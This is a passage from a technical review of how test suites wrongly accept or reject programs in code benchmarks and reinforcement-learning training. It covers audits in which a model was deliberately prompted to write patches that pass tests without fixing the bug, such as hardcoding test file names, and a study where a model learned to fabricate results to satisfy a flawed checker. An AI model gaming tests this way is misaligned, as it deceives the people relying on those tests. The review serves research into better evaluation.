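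Adding tests usually lowers *b*, but with diminishing returns. Suppose half of the wrong programs have a 50% chance of failing each random test, and the other half have a 1% chance. After ten tests, nearly all of the first group have failed, but 90% of the second group have passed every test, so the suite still accepts 45% of all wrong programs. After 100 tests, it accepts 18%. The wrong programs that still pass are mainly those with rare faults, and finding those faults requires tests that target them.

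### What tests don't examine

Even a suite that accepts only programs with correct answers may leave other qualities unchecked. One is security. A Python program could read its list of numbers like this:

```python
numbers = eval(input())
```

A program that reads its input with Python's `eval` function runs that input as code. The program works correctly if every test supplies a list such as `[2, -1, 3]`. But if it runs on a website, a visitor could enter a command that deletes files, and the program would execute it. A test with hostile input could catch this, but tests for a programming problem normally contain only valid input.

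Tests also don't measure whether people can read and change the program. Dijkstra treated this as a separate goal from correctness, because programmers have to be able to manage a large program as well as trust its results. A function of five clear lines can pass the same suite as one with a hundred lines of repeated special cases, but the longer one is harder to fix or extend.

A specification may also leave some behaviour undefined. The maximum-subarray specification covers only non-empty lists. Given an empty one, the buggy function returns 0, while the corrected version stops with an error because `numbers[0]` doesn't exist. Neither behaviour breaks the specification, but one of them may cause trouble in a larger program that sometimes passes an empty list. A harness that checks only the returned value can also miss side effects. It would accept a function that returns the right answer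 but overwrites the caller's list with its running sums.

The expected answer may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a method that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. Java can store text in several types of object, and the method should compare only the characters. The buggy version treated "abc" stored in one type as different from "abc" stored in another. A model shown this version wrote a test that required the two to be different, so the buggy method passes the test and a correct one fails.

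Shi and colleagues found 623 test files whose expected results disagreed with the function under test. The disagreement was visible because those tests failed when the researchers ran them. The test for the text comparison, however, passes on the code it came from, so a developer who has only that code gets no warning.

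## How often do real test suites misjudge programs?

Measured error rates for test suites on several benchmarks range from under 1% to more than half. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count. Suppose a model writes seven correct programs and three wrong ones for each of 100 problems. All the correct programs pass, and on 20 of the problems one wrong program also passes. Then 20% of the suites pass a wrong program, 6.7% of the wrong programs pass (20 of 300), and 2.8% of the passing programs are wrong (20 of 720). A paper could report any of these as its error rate, but someone deciding whether to trust a passing program needs the last one.

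The figures also depend on how researchers decide whether a program is wrong. They have used a contest site's verdict, a larger test suite, a comparison with a reference solution, or the opinion of a person or a model, all of which can also be mistaken.

### Contest problems and short functions

DeepMind's AlphaCode project released CodeContests in 2022 with many extra tests, added so that fewer wrong programs would pass. The developers made new inputs by altering existing ones, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters. Fu and colleagues, who built the Judge sandbox, later measured the effect on programs written by three language models. Of the wrong programs, 52.8% passed the public tests and 15.7% passed AlphaCode's added tests.

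Wrong programs written by stronger models were harder to catch. The added tests missed 10.7% of the wrong programs written by a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.0% of those written by DeepSeek-R1. A suite that works well for one model may therefore be too weak for a stronger one.

These rates are uncertain because of how the researchers labelled the programs. They counted a program as correct if it passed the public tests, AlphaCode's added tests and their own new tests. By that definition, each of the three suites should accept every correct program, yet AlphaCode's tests reportedly accept 89.1% of them. Either some labels came from elsewhere or repeated runs gave different verdicts.

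Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, used programs that people had submitted to contest sites and started from the sites' own verdicts. In a sample of 257 CodeContests problems, the existing tests accepted 8.27% of the wrong programs on average. This average is a poor guide to any particular problem, because the median was only 0.60%, while 43 problems had tests that accepted more than 20%.

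AlphaCode's added tests also rejected correct programs. Chambon and colleagues cite *CodeContests+* (2025), which found that only 67.1% of the altered inputs met the constraints in the problem statement. On more than 4,000 problems, the tests rejected nearly all correct submissions.

The best-known enlarged test suites for short functions come from EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced in 2023. EvalPlus adds tests to HumanEval and to MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. MBPP has about three tests per task, and the enlarged version, MBPP+, has about 105. EvalPlus gets some inputs from a language model, varies them automatically to make more, and runs a reference solution to find the expected outputs.

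*Themis*, a 2026 conference paper by Ye, Liu and colleagues, reports scores on both the original and the larger test suites. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's score drops from 88.4% to 84.1% on HumanEval and from 83.5% to 71.7% on MBPP. Across the paper's four starting models, the larger suites reject 5% to 14% of the programs that passed HumanEval and 14% to 18% of those that passed MBPP. Some of the rejected MBPP programs may fail only because they implement a different reading of a brief task description than the reference solution does.

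### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for bug fixing, uses real problems reported on GitHub. An agent writes a patch, and the harness runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that the people who wrote those tests already had the fix. They usually wanted to make sure the bug didn't return, not to catch every wrong patch someone else might write.

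*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality. For each task, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 was given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. If one passed, another model wrote 6 to 12 inputs for comparing that patch's behaviour with the reference patch's.

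An audit found that on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. One patch applied its encryption settings only to the exact file names in the test. An earlier version of the audit reported 28.6%, but on three of those tasks the patches counted as wrong were actually the correct fix. In the R2E-Gym tasks, between 2 and 4 of 16 suites accepted a wrong patch.

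A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, raised the SWE-bench rate to 57.8%, or 32.0% when it couldn't see the reference patch. These rates depend as much on the attacker as on the tests. They may include some valid alternative fixes, because two good patches can differ on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention. Counting only differences on inputs from the bug report gives rates of 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

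An attack shows what the tests would allow, but ordinary agents aren't usually trying to write wrong patches. Other measurements start from patches that had already passed:

| Passing patches examined | Judged wrong | How |
|---|---|---|
| 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% | Failed a strengthened suite |
| 873 training examples from SWE-smith | 6.9% | Differed from the reference on the reported bug, and a model judged them wrong |
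| 485 training examples from R2E-Gym | 5.4% | Same method |
| 384 training examples from Open-SWE-Traces | 2.3% | Similar method, with more model reviews |

The first row comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), whose stronger tests lowered the best agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. The other rows come from Rajan.

The SWE-smith figure depends heavily on what counts as a wrong patch. Of the 873 patches, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference on an input described in the bug report. A model that reviewed these cases judged more than half of them harmless, often because only the order or format of the output differed. A second model was stricter, and 10.5% of the patches were judged wrong by at least one of the two. No person checked the models' labels.

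Two audits of another benchmark, DeepSWE (not Together AI's agent of the same name), disagree even more. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong, and cites another audit, TestJack, that rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits examined different models and attempts, and defined "wrong" differently. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed, so 0.9% is a minimum.

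### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original benchmark often rejected correct patches. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests.

The screening missed many problems. In *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions.

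The 59.4% figure applies to a sample of often-failed tasks, not to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct patches makes a model fail, so tasks with such tests are more likely to end up in that sample. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks. If the 362 tasks outside the sample were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate could be higher, because o3 may have solved some tasks by happening to write the one kind of patch that an unfair test accepts.

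The same sample would be a poor place to look for false positives, because a lenient test makes a task easier to pass. Rajan compared results from 134 entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard. Pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks where the stronger attacker had passed the tests with incorrect code than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this gap probably reflects how easy the tasks are to pass by any means, since an attacker also has to pass the tests.

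OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of them, or 66%:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
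| Grading setup or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first three defects make correct patches fail. In one task, the instructions were to use the name of an application's folder, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference patch removed ".app", a step the instructions didn't mention. In other tasks, the test program started up to 128 parallel workers for a small file, crashed, and reported that no tests had run.

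The 66% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 30%, because nearly half of the 480 flagged tasks needed only a change to the grading setup, such as running one package's tests instead of the whole project's. Excluding those tasks and the ones in the "other" row leaves 231, or 32% of all audited tasks. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two audits may not have flagged the same tasks.

Dan and colleagues checked each edit to the instructions by having an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch write a solution from the new text. They kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This guards against rejecting correct patches, but it doesn't make weak tests stronger. The engineers generally removed tasks with weak tests instead of writing new tests.

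The repaired benchmark evidently still has inadequate tests. Rajan tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 of its 642 tasks and succeeded on 23. One patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests.

### How to build a stronger suite

Most methods for strengthening a suite follow a similar sequence. The maximum-subarray problem can serve as an example.

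First, a language model usually writes a program to generate inputs, because one program can make hundreds of lists, including some with 100,000 numbers. The next step is to check each input against the problem's rules. An empty list, for instance, breaks the rules and could crash a correct program.

A trusted solution then supplies the expected output for each input. Any bug in that solution becomes part of the tests, so some methods run two solutions and keep only the inputs for which both give the same output.

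The last two steps use programs already known to be correct or wrong. A test is worth keeping if a wrong program fails it, as the function that starts `best` at 0 fails on [-3, -1]. Another list of positive numbers that catches no wrong program only adds running time. If many programs known to be correct fail a test, the test may be invalid or too slow, or the problem may have several right answers.

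For Klear-CodeTest, Fu and colleagues have a model generate 80 ordinary inputs and 20 unusual ones per problem. They rely on agreement between two trusted solutions instead of a separate check of the rules. If the inputs cause errors or disagreement, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three times. The final collection has 27,965 problems, averaging 86 tests each.

Agreement between two solutions won't reveal a bug they share. It also fails when a problem has several right answers, as about a quarter of Codeforces problems do. These problems need a custom checker, so the researchers had a model write one for each of 700 problems. Only 334 of the checkers gave the right verdict on more than 95% of the tests. After a model reviewed and repaired the checkers, 426 met that threshold, leaving 39% of the problems without a reliable checker.

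In Themis, Ye and colleagues have a model first write a program that checks the rules and then write the input generator. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, they obtained tests for 92.1% of the TACO problems they tried. To get a variety of wrong programs, they asked models of different sizes to imitate programmers of different abilities. TACO's original tests caught 89.3% of these wrong programs, the new tests caught 95.6%, and tests made with the EvalPlus method caught 66.2%.

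A reduced suite of about 20 tests per problem still caught 94.7%. The researchers chose those tests using wrong programs made in the same way as the ones in the evaluation, so the suite might miss more mistakes of other kinds. Unlike DeepCoder's developers, they kept the shortest inputs as well as the longest.

**RobustTests.** In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) collect programs that pass some but not all of the original tests. They show these programs to a model and ask it for inputs that make at least one of them fail. They then group the tests by which programs fail them and choose some from each group, so that the suite doesn't fill up with tests that check the same thing.

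This method focuses on nearly correct programs, which ordinary tests are most likely to misjudge. But its pool excludes the worst cases, wrong programs that pass every original test. The new tests may still catch some of those.

All three methods require problems with known solutions. AceCoder (Zhang et al., 2025) avoids this requirement by having a model write the problem, the tests and the reference solution together. This makes it much easier to produce training data in bulk, but if the model misinterprets its own problem, the solution and the tests can contain the same mistake.

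### Stricter tests also reject correct programs

Chambon and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same 257 problems, before and after adding generated tests:

| | Existing tests | With generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Correct programs accepted | 99.99% | 89.98% |

The new tests removed about three quarters of the false positives, but about 10% of the supposedly correct programs now failed. The researchers looked at individual problems and found that some tests had exposed real bugs in programs the contest site had accepted, while others were too slow or broke the rules of the problem. On one problem, the share of wrong programs accepted fell from 40.6% to 3.1%, but the share of correct programs accepted also fell, from 100% to 24.7%.

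Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how the suite will be used. Suppose that 5% of a model's programs are correct and the average rates in the table apply. About 39% of the programs that pass the existing tests would be correct, compared with about 69% of those that pass the generated tests. The generated tests are therefore better for someone who needs one working program, even though they reject a tenth of the correct ones. The exchange is worse for training, especially if the wrongly rejected programs are concentrated in a few problems, because an all-or-nothing reward would then teach the model nothing on those problems or push it away from correct programs.

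Chambon and colleagues remove a generated correctness test if more than 20% of the correct programs time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give a different answer. They limit the share of tests they remove from any one problem, and remove the worst tests first. They then drop a problem if more than 25% of its correct programs fail or at least 5% of its wrong programs still pass.

The 25% limit is deliberately loose, because a strict one would remove difficult problems and leave mostly easy ones. On one difficult problem, the new tests cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 20.3% to 3.0%, but also cut the share of correct programs accepted to 80.5%. The researchers kept the problem because they thought its original tests had missed many subtle errors. The cleaned collection still has only 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems, although the researchers had already removed many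 of the others before applying the limit, often because they lacked correct or wrong programs to test with.

Checking the rules automatically doesn't solve the problem either. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a checking program rejected about 30% of the generated tests, but people who inspected the remaining tests found that about 10% were still invalid. If those were spread randomly, nearly 99% of suites with 40 tests would contain at least one invalid test. The effect is probably smaller in practice, since invalid tests may cluster in certain problems and a correct program may still give the output an invalid test expects.

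Tests for bug fixes have the same problem. Rajan had a model write tests to reject patches known to be wrong. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference patch, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. Some of those 65 had a wrong import path, and others required the opposite of what the function's documentation described.

A second model judged whether each test blocked the wrong patch it was written for. Of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be checked by running the test, 30 were wrong. In the run without an execution check, the judge considered seven tasks repaired, but only one was. The remedy is to run every new test on both the reference patch and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. With this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026)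 applies a similar rule in its audit of SWE-Gym, where every suspected error must show up in a run.

### Do stronger tests produce better models?

The four groups that strengthened suites for contest problems also trained models on them. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved, and all the runs in it used all-or-nothing rewards or standard correctness training:

| Experiment | Earlier tests | Stronger tests |
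|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 57.3 | 59.1 |
| Ye and colleagues, four 7B models | 17.9 to 18.7 | 18.6 to 20.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Chambon and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Chambon and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| Chambon and colleagues, CWM 32B | 56.4 | 55.3 |

The scores aren't comparable between groups because they used different models and different sets of LiveCodeBench problems. Within each group, the differences are small. Fu and colleagues also chose the training problems separately for each suite, so some of their 1.8-point gain may come from the problems rather than the tests.

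All four of Ye and colleagues' models improved, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The paper's summary gives a larger gain for one of them, an average of 56.7 across three benchmarks, up from 52.7 with the original tests. But its individual scores average 53.9, so the gain is 1.2 points.

Their clearest result involves much weaker tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 randomly chosen problems from KodCode, a collection of model-generated problems, tests and solutions. So many programs passed that the rewards soon approached 1, leaving the model little to learn from. Its average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. On a filtered set of KodCode problems, replacing the tests with tests from Themis raised the average from 57.7 to 58.8.

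Zhang and colleagues also changed the reward, to make up for the invalid tests that their checks had missed. If a program passes *p* of *n* tests, it earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 1.1 & \text{if } p = n \\ -0.1 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 0.1 \cdot p/n & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward added 0.55 points to the 67.8 in the table. It added 1.19 points when the researchers left out the program that checks the rules, so that more invalid tests remained. The larger gain fits their explanation, though neither gain is large.

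Even a small amount of partial credit can help when a test is invalid. If one invalid test out of 40 rejects a correct program, the program's reward is 0.0975 instead of 1.1. But the same test may stop every candidate in the group from getting a full pass. GRPO then compares only the small rewards with each other. Dividing by their standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.1, so GRPO can still strongly reinforce the correct program. This would also explain why the results hardly changed when the researchers varied the factor between 0.05 and 0.20 but got worse when they set it to 0.

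Stronger tests may not always improve training. Chambon and colleagues' new tests caught far more wrong programs, yet all three models trained with them scored one to two points lower on LiveCodeBench. The models trained on only about 1,000 problems, and scores from repeated runs on the team's own benchmark varied by a similar amount. The drop may therefore be chance, but the experiment gives no sign of a gain.

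## What happens when a model is trained, or a program chosen, on faulty tests?

A faulty test suite usually makes the same mistake every time. If the suite for the maximum-subarray problem contains no all-negative list, the function that starts `best` at 0 always passes and scores as high as a correct program, however many attempts the model makes. Errors caused by an overloaded machine vary, so a correct program may time out in one training step and run without trouble in the next. Over many attempts these errors average out, and correct programs still score higher on average than wrong ones.

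Random errors are easier to study, because a researcher can simply flip some accurate verdicts. Most early experiments did this, and several found that models learn surprisingly well from noisy rewards. Experiments with errors that repeat have given more mixed results.

### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a suite accepts a share *a* of correct programs and a share *b* of wrong ones, and chance alone decides which. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program then earns *a* on average and a wrong one earns *b*. The difference, *J* = *a* - *b*, measures how well the suite separates them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO changes *p*, the probability that the model writes a wrong program:

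$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\dot p$ is the speed at which *p* changes, η is the learning rate, and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only *J* can change sign, so its sign determines the direction of change. If *J* is above 0, the model eventually stops writing wrong programs, and the errors only slow this down. At 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with planted errors.

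Real training stops long before the eventual result is reached, so random errors can still lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the model in that experiment scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

A stricter suite can have a lower *J*. In Chambon and colleagues' sample of CodeContests problems, the added tests caught more of the wrong programs but also rejected a tenth of the correct ones, which reduced *J* from about 0.92 to 0.88.

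Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to a fractional reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each and drew new errors each time a problem came up. In their main experiment, an error inverted every verdict in a rollout group. After training on accurate verdicts, the model's average reward on 90 other problems was 0.890. It stayed within a point of that with 20% of groups inverted and dropped by two points with 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the true effect at 20% could be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

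Inverting a whole group does little harm for a simple reason. If every reward *r* becomes 1 - *r*, every advantage *A* becomes -*A*. When this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is

$$(1-q)A - qA = (1-2q)A.$$

With 20% of groups inverted, the average push has 60% of its normal strength and still points the right way.

Errors that affect one candidate at a time do more damage, because they change how candidates rank within a group. They can also turn a tie, from which the model would have learned nothing, into a difference that GRPO enlarges. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of the individual verdicts, or all the verdicts of 10% of the candidates, the best score fell by 4.6 and 3.6 points respectively. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

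They also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.900 for real tests. A model's mistakes aren't random, because they depend on what the program looks like, but the smaller model probably also made more of them. One run with each model isn't enough to tell how much each of these lowered the scores.

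### Errors that a model can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added repeatable errors to a checker for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756. One version rejected correct answers that used a particular format for formulas. A model trained with this checker stopped using that format and ended up about as good as a model trained with an accurate one.

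Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, the model soon learned to give close answers. By about step 50, nearly every answer earned the reward, so the model had little to learn from and stopped improving.

Other versions accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python code that would not be run, then made up the result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.

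The checker's error rate before training did little to predict this collapse, because the model rarely wrote "python" at first. The outcome depended on how much extra reward the word brought and whether the model used it often enough for training to reinforce it. When a word worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

In programming, the closest honest equivalent is a habit that passes many weak test suites, such as writing a slow brute-force solution when the tests contain only short inputs. A gap in one problem's tests that lets through a single odd program doesn't teach the model such a habit. This difference matters for three studies that trained models on code with faulty tests.

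### Mixing in problems with faulty tests

In *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a team at NVIDIA trained reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and then on code, using an all-or-nothing reward for the code. The team had collected 8,520 contest problems with carefully chosen tests. They then ran two experiments in which they mixed in worse problems.

In one experiment, researchers added training problems whose tests they couldn't verify or whose official solution failed a test. The model stopped improving at a lower level of performance. The researchers suspect that it had learned to avoid correct algorithms that the faulty tests rejected, and then didn't use them on evaluation problems that needed them.

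In the other experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues added problems with weak tests, including some from DeepCoder's training set. DeepCoder's developers had filtered their problems, but the researchers found wrong programs that passed all the selected tests and failed the official ones. Accuracy on the evaluation set suddenly dropped midway through training. The researchers think the model had learned to ignore corner cases or to write slow brute-force programs, which failed the stricter evaluation tests.

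They didn't test either explanation. Their discussion doesn't give the size of the effects or the number of faulty problems they added, and it doesn't describe a run that added the same number of problems with good tests. The added problems may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty, so the experiments give reason to be cautious about faulty tests but don't measure their effect.

### The same problems with weak and strong tests

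Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a more controlled comparison, in which two versions of the training differed only in their tests. One rewarded programs that passed the original MBPP tests, and the other used only the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+. Both used the same 250 MBPP problems, settings and five random seeds. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 400 steps with eight candidates per group and an all-or-nothing reward.

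Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criteria before collecting the data. The question was whether training on the weak tests would lower the score on 292 other problems by 1.5 points or more. Zhang scored both versions with the extra tests, which if anything favoured the version that had trained on such tests.

The model trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other model, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the other problems. With 95% confidence, that loss was no more than 0.75 points. The extra reward therefore came from the weakness of the tests, not from an ability that the other model lacked.

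The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the training changed the model too little for faulty tests to do much damage. It raised scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, so a loss of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and almost half of the gain.

About 15% of the programs that earned a reward from the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 failed programs and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an input that the problem didn't allow, assumed a different convention or ran out of time. The uncertainty range for the confirmed share is wide, 36% to 61%, because the cases cluster in a few problems. Zhang's estimate also fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as he found more faults in the extra tests. For two other small models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

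### Why the wrong programs didn't spread

The model always had an incentive to write these wrong programs, but it didn't write them more often as training went on. Their share of rewarded programs was about the same in the first and last quarters of training. Zhang then repeated the comparison for 800 steps with the two other models, using three seeds each, and again found no increase. For one of those models, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

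GRPO explains part of this. If a group contains a correct program and a wrong one that the tests accept, both earn a reward of 1 and have the same advantage, so training encourages both equally. A group pushes the model purely towards errors only if every passing program in it is wrong. If one wrong program passes and seven fail, for example, the wrong one that passes has an advantage of +2.65. Among groups with at least one passing program, 12% to 14% had only wrong programs passing, depending on the model.

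The model did not repeat one trick either. In the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When Zhang sampled the untrained models on such problems, most of the same wrong outputs already appeared. Training on the weak tests failed to correct existing mistakes, but there was no sign in the experiment that it introduced new ones.

Zhang identified the weak test suites before training, using a check that took little compute. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, kept those that passed the original tests, and measured how many of them failed the extra tests. On problems where the check found such failures, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst suites out of 250 would remove about half of the false positives.

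Training on weak tests could harm performance on particular kinds of problem without lowering the average much. Among the evaluation problems that the same check flagged, the model trained on weak tests scored 1.6 points lower than its counterpart. But Zhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and the difference was reversed in one of the other two models.

### Bug-fixing tasks that reject correct fixes

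False negatives caused the clearest losses in bug fixing. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (November 2026) audits SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub. Two language models examined every check in the tests that should go from failing to passing after a fix. If either model thought a check might reject a correct fix, the models wrote an alternative fix that followed the bug report and ran the tests on it. The audit counted a task as flawed only if the tests rejected an alternative fix.

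Of 2,001 tasks judged in this way, 55% were flawed. The researchers then looked at a sample of 512 tasks that a base model had attempted eight times each. A test rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks the model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A model's repeated failure is therefore poor evidence that a task is hard. In one case, adding one sentence to the bug report raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight.

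Whether an alternative fix is reasonable is a matter of judgement. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged checks without knowing the verdicts, and for 33 of them both agreed that the task didn't determine the required detail. Even if the audit counts somewhat too many tasks as flawed, that wouldn't explain such a large contrast. Under a separate set of human labels, the shares were 61% and 21%.

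Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. This removes many flawed tasks but barely changes what the model learns, because tasks it never solves almost always produce zero-signal groups. Of the groups that carried a signal, only 0.9% came from flawed tasks that the model never solved, while 19.5% came from flawed tasks that it sometimes solved. This filter keeps all of the latter.

In one task, the model must add a warning for when a pandas function receives data in an outdated form. The bug report doesn't say how to word the warning, but the test requires the original developers' exact sentence. All eight patches in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence earned 1, while four others earned 0 only because their wording differed, so training on this group rewards the model for guessing the developers' wording.

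### Does repairing the tasks help?

The researchers removed or repaired the flawed tasks and released the remaining 1,087 as SWE-Gym-Verified. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets had about the same difficulty. All the runs used an all-or-nothing reward. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro:

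| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Auditing raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points. The results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but when averaged over both, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the original ones. Replacing only the never-solved tasks gave no consistent benefit. Removing misleading rewards may not explain all of the improvement, because the audit also replaced impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones, which gave the model more to learn from.

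False positives were common too. Of 1,854 different patches that passed the tests on audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong, and another 37.3% were unclear. The researchers confirmed an error by finding an input on which the original code and the reference fix behaved the same but the patch behaved differently. They turned those inputs into new tests for 143 of the 512 tasks.

The last row of the table shows no clear gain from these tests. The average reward on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points, mostly because the new tests rejected patches that would otherwise have passed. The trained model passed the new tests only 0.4 to 1.8 points more often than a model that had never trained on them.

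The new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives, so this was a weak treatment. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they can't show whether the model now writes fewer such patches. *Arctic-SWE* reports a gain from strengthening the tests for 4,889 tasks where they had been too loose, but the result comes from single runs.

### Why the studies disagree about false positives

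Chen, Yang and colleagues saw accuracy drop after they added problems with weak tests, while the other two studies could detect no clear effect of false positives. Several differences could explain this:

| Study | Model size | Tasks | Change in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | 7 or 14 billion | Contest problems | Added problems with weak tests |
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion | Short functions | Replaced about 3 tests with about 105 |
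| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* | 9 billion | Bug fixes | Added tests to 143 of 512 tasks |

Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the bug-fixing model was larger than the smaller of NVIDIA's two models. How much training changes the model seems to matter more. Training on code raised NVIDIA's smaller model from 44.4% to 51.8% on LiveCodeBench, a much larger change than any in Zhang's experiment. The NVIDIA team also saw the drop only midway through training, so a shorter run might have missed it.

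The kind of error may also matter. A slow brute-force program can pass the weak tests of many contest problems, so a model could learn to write such programs routinely. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment had little in common. This fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. But nobody has tested this explanation on the NVIDIA data, and a fault in the added problems could also have caused the drop.

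Researchers could settle this by training a model the size of NVIDIA's on problems with weak tests, using the weak tests in some runs and the official tests in others. They would need several long runs of each kind, and should count how often the model writes brute-force programs as training goes on.

### What a fractional reward might change

These three studies rewarded only full passes, so they don't directly show how faulty tests affect a model trained on the fraction of tests passed. Plesner and colleagues used the fraction, but the errors in their tests were random.

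If a test suite lacks the test that would catch a bug, rewarding the fraction of tests passed helps no more than rewarding only programs that pass them all, because a wrong program that passes every test gets a reward of 1 either way.

A wrong stored answer should do less harm when the reward is the fraction of tests passed than when it is all-or-nothing. Suppose one of a suite's ten tests wrongly expects 0 for [-3, -1]. In a group of four programs, the function that starts at 0 passes all ten tests, two correct programs pass nine, and a poor attempt passes two. As in the earlier example with these pass rates, the all-or-nothing reward makes the two correct programs less likely, while the fraction makes them more likely. Scoring by the fraction would also rank the four pandas patches with differently worded warnings just below the two that matched the test.

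But scoring by the fraction passed also means that a faulty test can affect groups that would otherwise give no training signal. When the candidates are almost tied, GRPO can strongly reinforce one of them for passing a single extra test, even if that test is invalid. How these effects balance out is an open question.

### Choosing the program that passes most tests

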